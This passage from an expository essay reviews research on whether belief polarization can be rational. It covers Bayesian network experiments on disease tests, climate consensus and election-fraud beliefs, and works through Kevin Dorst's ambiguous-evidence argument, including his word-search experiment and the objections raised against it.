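To check whether their examples were unusual, Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for three types of network in which two people's beliefs can move apart. In six simulations of 20,000 trials each, the imaginary people's beliefs moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. This is weak evidence about real disagreements, which don't arise from randomly generated probabilities. The simulations also counted changes in probability as small as 0.001 of a percentage point.

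We can learn more from an experiment, because the researchers could control what people believed beforehand. A patient has one of four diseases, two of them "allozedic" and two "hypozedic", and the treatment depends only on the class. Suppose a doctor thinks the chances are 5% for L1 and 30% for L2, the allozedic diseases, and 40% for Y1 and 25% for Y2, the hypozedic ones. The doctor is then 65% confident that the disease is hypozedic. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time.

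If one test indicates L1 and another indicates Y1, the doctor should trust the second test more, because Y1 is common and L1 is rare. The doctor's confidence that the patient has a hypozedic disease should then rise from 65% to 82%. If the tests indicate L2 and Y2 instead, it should fall from 65% to 50%. A doctor with the opposite priors should move the other way in each case, so the L1 and Y1 results should drive the two doctors apart.

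Jern and colleagues recruited 417 people online and showed them a chart in which the diseases differed even more in how common they were. Each person then saw two conflicting test results. Some first had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. In a control group, the tests named only the class of disease, so the results cancelled out.

When the results should have made people less certain, 63% of those who made the choice and 52% of those who did not became less certain, compared with 39% and 38% in the control group. When the results should have made people more certain, 43% of those who made the choice became more certain, compared with 22% in the control group. Those who did not make it were also more likely than the control group to become more certain, but their most common response, at 40%, was to become less certain. People's priors therefore influenced whether they became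 more or less certain, but fewer than half polarized when they should have.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. Again, when the results called for more confidence, more people became more certain than in the control group (45% compared with 31%). But average certainty rose no more than in the control group, so smaller gains or larger losses among other people must have offset the difference. When the results called for less confidence, average certainty fell substantially.

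The model that best fitted these answers describes a person who can keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. On average, such a person changes their mind less than an ideal reasoner would. This limit seems to have reduced polarization here, although psychologists often blame polarization on limited thinking.

Made-up diseases give people little reason to prefer one answer. In a second study, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues described problems in participants' home states, such as acid in lakes, that could have either of two types of cause. Half the participants read that one type would raise their own taxes by 5%. This group rated the problem as more likely to affect them personally, but the cost had no detectable effect on how they revised their beliefs. As before, mixed evidence that should have polarized people changed the direction in which they revised their beliefs but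 did not increase their average certainty.

People are more tempted to think wishfully about a real election than about an imaginary tax. *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a study of the 2016 US presidential race, found that people gave more weight to information that favoured the result they wanted, whether or not they expected it. It found little evidence that their expectations had a separate effect. This wishful thinking cannot be defended by modelling people's beliefs as a network, because it depends on what they want to be true.

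### Climate change and distrust of scientists

Cook and Lewandowsky, in *Rational Irrationality* (2016), applied a similar network to a real dispute. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians, some of whom first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, this message raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among people who strongly supported free markets. In the United States, the strongest free-market supporters who read it were less accepting than those who had not.

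The network included people's support for free markets and their trust in climate scientists. Cook and Lewandowsky fitted it to people's answers and estimated that an American who neither accepted human-caused warming nor trusted the scientists would still see an 84% chance of a scientific consensus, compared with 48% for a similar Australian. The researchers suggest that the distrustful Americans expected scientists to fake agreement. Someone who expects this would not be surprised by a consensus even if humans were not causing warming, and news of one may even confirm their suspicions.

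The evidence for this backlash is fairly weak. The effects were small, and the study compared different people, so it did not observe anyone changing their mind. Cook and Lewandowsky cite another American study in which a message about the consensus moved conservatives more than liberals towards accepting human-caused warming.

### Are the background beliefs made up afterwards?

A theorist with enough freedom to invent background beliefs can make almost any change of opinion look rational. Nobody asked the students in the death penalty experiment what they thought most experts believed. Jern and colleagues accept this, and claim only that their explanation is plausible and that the original results cannot rule it out.

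Some of their other reconstructions seem more strained. In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, committed Christians became more certain of their faith after reading that church leaders had covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus, while less religious people became less certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that believers expect their faith to be challenged often if Christianity is true. But their network represents the story only as another challenge and leaves out what the covered-up evidence was supposed to show.

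The best reply is to measure people's background beliefs first. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) did this for political claims from sources that might be biased. Participants read a conversation about a government policy and estimated what a character should believe before and after hearing a source's claim. Across two studies, a network given each participant's earlier estimates predicted the later ones. However, participants were judging what someone else should think about a fictional country, which may be easier than being fair about their own politics.

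In *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (2023), Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager surveyed 1,642 Americans about election fraud during the vote count. Someone already sure that most people voted for their candidate has some reason to see a reported defeat as a sign of fraud. A Bayesian model with a full set of such beliefs explained people's answers better than models of wishful thinking did.

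*Reasoning about climate change* points out that people who doubt a source because it contradicts their prior beliefs may be reasoning correctly. An experiment that does not account for these beliefs therefore cannot show that political loyalty distorted anyone's judgement.

### Can a prior be coherent but unjustified?

Even if the background beliefs are real, they may be bad ones. According to *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*, people who still thought the 2020 election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another were acting rationally, though with strongly skewed priors. Being rational in this sense offers little reassurance, because a conspiracy theorist's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another, as Bayes' rule requires.

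Defenders can reply that they were only assessing how people update their beliefs. This narrower claim is still useful because it traces the mistake to people's prior beliefs. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues describe the election beliefs as "rational inference from biased prior beliefs", and suggest that changing them may mean addressing several connected beliefs together, not just debunking the claim of fraud. But defenders who reply this way give up any claim that the resulting opinions are reasonable. Cook and Lewandowsky likewise leave open whether it could be rational to expect scientists to fake a consensus.

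Alice's own beliefs are open to the same criticism. In her network, no arrow connects the truth about deterrence to what the experts think, so experts are no more likely to believe in deterrence if it is real. Her 88% is coherent, but to be justified, she needs grounds outside the calculation for this very low opinion of experts and for thinking that they disagree with her.

### Does more evidence bring people together?

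A theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that Bayesians who have ruled nothing out will converge on the truth if the evidence can eventually distinguish all the possibilities. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) explains that they may stay apart forever if it cannot.

Whether Alice and Bob eventually agree about deterrence depends on whether the experts are right. If the experts are right, about 90% of studies will point to the truth, and both Alice and Bob will eventually find it. If the experts are wrong, in whichever direction, the studies will keep splitting evenly. Alice and Bob will become certain that the experts are wrong, but they won't be able to learn from more studies of this kind whether deterrence is real. Alice's confidence in it will approach 94% and Bob's 6%.

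Danenberg shows that the same evidence can rationally drive people apart on several political issues at once. Suppose people learn that the best policies on the economy and immigration are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. In Danenberg's example, someone who was 62.5% confident in the liberal policy on each issue becomes 75% confident in both, while an opponent's confidence falls from 37.5% to 25%.

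Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement by finding out what most experts think. On the assumptions they share, the evenly split studies would imply that deterrence is real if a reliable survey showed that most experts reject it, and that it is not real if the survey showed that most accept it.

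## Predictable changes of belief and Dorst's defence

Jern and colleagues showed that Alice and Bob can rationally move apart after reading one study on each side of the death penalty debate. But if they follow Bayes' rule, neither can expect before reading that their confidence will, on average, rise or fall. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that real people often can foresee which way their opinions will shift, and that such shifts can still be rational.

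### Why the average cannot move

Suppose exactly one of the results *E₁*, *E₂* and so on will occur. The law of total probability gives the first line below. A Bayesian who sees a result adopts the probability of *H* given that result as their posterior, which gives the second line.

*P(H)* = *P(E₁)* × *P(H | E₁)* + *P(E₂)* × *P(H | E₂)* + …

*P(H)* = the average posterior probability of *H*

A person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Philosophers call this rule Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

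Alice's figures fit this rule. She thinks a single study is equally likely to support deterrence or oppose it, so her two possible posteriors, about 93% and 67%, average to the 80% she started with.

With two studies, she has a 40% chance of mixed results, which would raise her confidence to 88%. She has a 30% chance of two supporting results, which would raise it to 96%, and a 30% chance of two opposing ones, which would lower it to 54%. She will probably end up more confident, but the possible fall is large enough to keep the average at 80%.

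The psychologists who ran the death penalty experiment knew that every student would read mixed results. If the students reasoned like Alice and Bob, the psychologists could have predicted which way each student's beliefs would shift, but the students could not have.

### Updates that fail the test

Anyone who grows more confident whatever the evidence violates Reflection. If a favourable result would take someone from 70% to 80% and an unfavourable one would take them from 70% to 75%, the average of their possible later probabilities cannot be 70%. In 1967, the psychologists Pitz, Downing and Reinhold reported this kind of behaviour in people who revised their probabilities as evidence arrived piece by piece. The participants' confidence tended to keep growing even when some of the evidence went against them.

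In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled people who misread new information as supporting what they already believe. Suppose someone wants to know whether hypothesis A or hypothesis B is true, and each signal points to the true one 60% of the time. A first signal for A raises their confidence in A from 50% to 60%. From then on, they unknowingly misread half of all signals for B as signals for A. If the next signal seems to favour A, their confidence will rise to 69%, but it should rise only to 63%, because the signal may be a misread signal for B. An observer who knew about the misreading could expect the next signal to raise the person's confidence from 60% to 65% on average.

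Rabin and Schrag show that such people are overconfident. Whichever hypothesis they favour is less likely to be true than they think, and may even be more likely false than true. In the example, if B is true and the person leans towards A, 70% of signals will still seem to favour A, so more evidence can make them almost certain of A. This person's prior was fine, so the mistake lies entirely in how they read the evidence.

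### Can people foresee their own opinions?

One of Dorst's examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on facts about the world. Most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict what he would come to believe at each university. Choosing Oxford gave him no evidence that the distinction was sound.

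It is harder to show that people with ordinary political opinions violate Reflection, because they may not know which side they will join. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, avoids this difficulty by looking at pairs of opinions. Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between them. He is therefore 50% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. But he is about to get involved in politics, and he knows that most people who get involved come to accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he sees a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are false. Then he should expect his future confidence that they are either both true or both false to average at least 56%.

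Nathan could escape the argument by suspecting from the start that one party is right about most things. Dorst answers this with a more general proof, which assumes that Nathan doesn't expect the two claims to become less correlated in his mind. This assumption is open to question because the proof measures correlation by covariance, which shrinks as a person makes up their mind and is zero for someone certain of both claims. If Nathan starts out thinking that the claims go together, he should expect the covariance to fall just because he expects to become surer. So the argument works against people who see no connection between the issues, but not against everyone.

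People may also predict changes in their opinions because they expect to handle evidence badly. Dorst predicted that a book by Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that one by Thomas Piketty would make him less so. The philosopher Bernhard Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018), argues that one-sided reading should not predictably change the opinion of someone who knows it is one-sided. Jurors know that the prosecution will mention only incriminating facts, so they should keep an open mind if its case is about as strong as they expected. Likewise, a reader who picks up a creationist book should already have allowed for the difficulties it will raise for evolution. If these are milder than expected, the book should make the reader more confident in evolution.

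Dorst therefore has to show that opinions shift predictably, and also explain how a shift that people can foresee could be rational.

### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it leaves a rational person unsure how confident it is rational to be. He counts an update as rational if the person expects it to make their beliefs no less accurate, and their decisions no worse, than they would be without it. He proves that if evidence is never ambiguous, the updates that meet this standard are exactly the ones that obey Reflection, but if evidence can be ambiguous, some updates meet the standard and still violate Reflection.

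His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. P?A?ET can, as "planet", but P?G?ER cannot. A fair coin was tossed to choose her string, and she gets one that can be completed if it landed heads and one that cannot if it landed tails. When there is a word, she finds it half the time.

If she finds a word, she can be certain that the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, the standard Bayesian answer is that her confidence in heads should fall to 1/3, because a quarter of all trials have a word she misses and half have no word.

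Dorst thinks she has more evidence than this. Some strings look "word-like", and she may respond to this without being sure she has seen it. In his model, a string is word-like exactly when it has a completion, so when she fails to find a completion that exists, her confidence should rise to 2/3.

| What happens | Chance | Standard confidence in a word | Confidence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
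| There is a word and Haley finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The two columns differ only when Haley misses a word, and then the 2/3 in Dorst's model is closer to the truth than the standard 1/3. The update in Dorst's model is therefore never less accurate than the standard one. Yet Haley can expect it to raise her confidence from 50% to about 58%.

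Haley cannot conclude that there must be a word just by noticing that her confidence is 2/3. She may know how confident she is, but she does not know whether she ought to be that confident.

### Looking for flaws on purpose

Kelly thought selective scrutiny could justify extra confidence only if people were unaware of doing it. Dorst disagrees, because looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word. Someone who finds a flaw knows what to make of it, but someone who finds nothing may wonder whether they missed one. This is true even if they know they chose to search only the unwelcome study.

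Suppose someone is 25% confident that guns increase safety and is examining a study that supports the claim. There is a 50% chance that the study has a flaw, and if it does, a 50% chance that they will find it. Their confidence should be 20% if the study is flawed and 30% if it is sound. A standard Bayesian would go down to 20% after finding a flaw and up to 27% after finding none, so their expected confidence stays at 25%. In Dorst's model, the person should go up to 27% only if there is no flaw. If they miss one, they should go down to 23%. Their expected confidence is then 24.2%, a drop of less than one point, but similar drops could add up over many studies.

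Dorst also argues that people who care only about accuracy will often choose to examine the unwelcome study. Defending a belief teaches people to answer objections to it, which makes them better at finding flaws in evidence against it. When they find a flaw, they are left with clear evidence. He simulated two groups of 100 people who all started at 50% confidence in a claim. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. Everyone examined whichever study they expected to improve their accuracy most. The groups' average confidence ended at 60% and 39%, respectively. The simulation assumes that a failed search leaves evidence ambiguous in Dorst's sense, so it is not evidence that real searches do.

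### The word-search experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online and kept the answers of the 225 who passed his attention checks. Each person judged four coin tosses. In one group, heads meant that a string had a completion, and in the other, tails did. After people searched for a completion, their average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second.

Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns. For some, heads meant that the urn held one black marble and one of another colour, and tails meant that it held no black marble. For the rest, the meanings of heads and tails were swapped. A black marble showed for certain how the coin had landed, just as finding a word did, and any other marble was weak evidence for the opposite result. Unlike in the word searches, though, participants didn't have to wonder whether they had missed something. The two groups averaged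 54.6% and 48.1%, a gap of 6.5 points, compared with 21 points in the word searches.

The experiment shows that Dorst could predict how people's opinions would shift. As he acknowledges, it does not show that they could have predicted this themselves. Nor does it show that they were rational. When a string had no completion, average confidence hardly moved from 50%, although failing to find a word is evidence that there isn't one. People may have given failed searches too little weight. Dorst used the urns to control for this kind of mistake, but the right response to a failed search is much harder to work out than the right response to a marble, because people must judge how often they miss words.

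The most direct test of the model also failed. Dorst had predicted that people who found no word would be more confident that there was one when there actually was. Among those who reported finding nothing, average confidence was 42% when there was a word and 39% when there was not, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's figures are 67% and 33%. Dorst then counted people as having found a word only if they were 100% confident, because many who reported finding one were much less sure. The averages became 52% and 45%, a statistically significant difference. But he chose this measure after seeing the data, and it counts anyone who found the word and answered 99% as having missed it. That would produce a difference even if people had no sense of which strings were word-like.

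Dorst also reports that the squared error of people's opinions (the square of the gap between their confidence and the truth) fell from 0.25 to 0.17 after the searches. However, this is the error of each group's average opinion. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so their average squared error was still about 0.25, the same as if everyone had answered 50% every time.

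### Can Haley just update on finding nothing?

A standard Bayesian can reply that Haley always learns something definite, even if only "I found nothing". *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this reply. If a string also feels word-like to Haley, that feeling is another observation, and she can have a prior for how often it occurs when there is a word and when there isn't.

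Suppose Haley gets the feeling from two thirds of the words she misses and from one third of the strings without a word. When she finds no word, her confidence should be 1/2 if she has the feeling and 1/5 if she does not. Her average confidence over all trials is then 1/2, as Reflection requires. Dorst answers that this calculation assumes she is always certain which signal she received. He thinks people can respond to a difference that they cannot identify with certainty, just as a person can be humble without knowing it.

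A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested exploiting Haley with a pair of bets. In one version, a gambler pays her 50 cents before the search for a bet that pays $1 on heads. After the search, the gambler buys a bet that pays $1 on tails, at the price she then considers fair. With the figures in Dorst's model, the two bets together cost the gambler 50 cents if she finds a word, 83 cents if there is a word but she misses it, and $1.17 if there is no word, or about 92 cents on average. Haley must pay out $1 on one of the bets, so she loses about 8 cents a round on average, though not in every round. Dorst's proof that nobody can guarantee her a loss concerns bets with terms fixed in advance, whereas here the price of the second bet depends on what she comes to believe.

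Salow, like Dorst, connects predictable shifts with uncertainty about one's own evidence, but draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose I want to believe that I am popular. I ask a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if I am popular, and to shine a red light on it if I am not. Some philosophers think that seeing a red wall gives conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall under red light gives no evidence either way. If so, looking at the wall might prove that I am popular and could never count against it. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that people's evidence must always establish what their evidence is, which would rule out the kind of ambiguity Dorst needs.

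The wall case has the same structure as Dorst's simplest example of a rational update that violates Reflection. In that example, a person becomes certain in the good case and stays at 50% in the bad one, so their average confidence rises to 75%. Salow also describes more extreme schemes, which would give me evidence that I am popular whether or not I am. Dorst can reject those because nobody could expect to become more accurate that way. But to avoid Salow's conclusion about the wall, he needs a reason to treat the wall case differently from the word case. Salow allows for such a reason by limiting the argument to inquiries that collect new evidence. Haley already knows the word "planet" and is searching her memory for it, and Salow leaves open whether that kind of inquiry could be biased on purpose.

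### From one search to a thousand

An expected rise from 50% to 58% is much weaker than the settled opinion Cohen could foresee. To get a stronger prediction, Dorst has Haley repeat the task with many coins. After 1,000 searches, her average confidence in heads should be about 58%, so she should be almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. She can predict this at the start, when she thinks that claim is about 50% likely.

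Dorst's original standard does not allow this. He proves that if each update in a series meets the standard, the whole series does too. But Haley cannot expect to become more accurate by becoming almost certain of something that she thinks is no more likely to be true than false.

He therefore makes two changes. First, an update has to improve only a person's beliefs about questions they should care about. Someone who forgets what they ate for lunch last Tuesday becomes less accurate about it, but is not irrational. Second, Haley forgets each string after searching it. She keeps the confidence she had after the search, but she can no longer ask whether the string was word-like, so she stops wondering whether that confidence was right. Each step then meets the weaker standard, although the series as a whole does not.

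Dorst's defence depends heavily on which questions Haley should care about. He conjectures that predictable polarization would disappear if she also had to become more accurate about what it is rational to believe about the coins. He does not think she is at fault for ignoring that question, but people who know that their searches favour one side have an obvious reason to ask it.

Haley could also notice the problem by counting the words she found. She knows she finds half of all words, so finding about 250 suggests that about 500 coins landed heads. But her opinions about the individual coins imply about 583 heads. With 1,000 fair coins, the chance of that many heads is less than one in a million. Dorst says Haley cannot tell which opinions to lower and would expect to lose accuracy by lowering any of them. This may explain why she leaves each opinion alone, but she can still use the number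 of words she found as evidence about the total number of heads.

Dorst concedes that people choosing a policy for their whole lives would expect to be more accurate if they did not scrutinise selectively. Looking harder at the unwelcome study seems best only when they consider one pair of studies at a time. His argument therefore supports each separate decision to do so, but not making it a habit, and people who can commit themselves in advance have reason to examine both sides equally.
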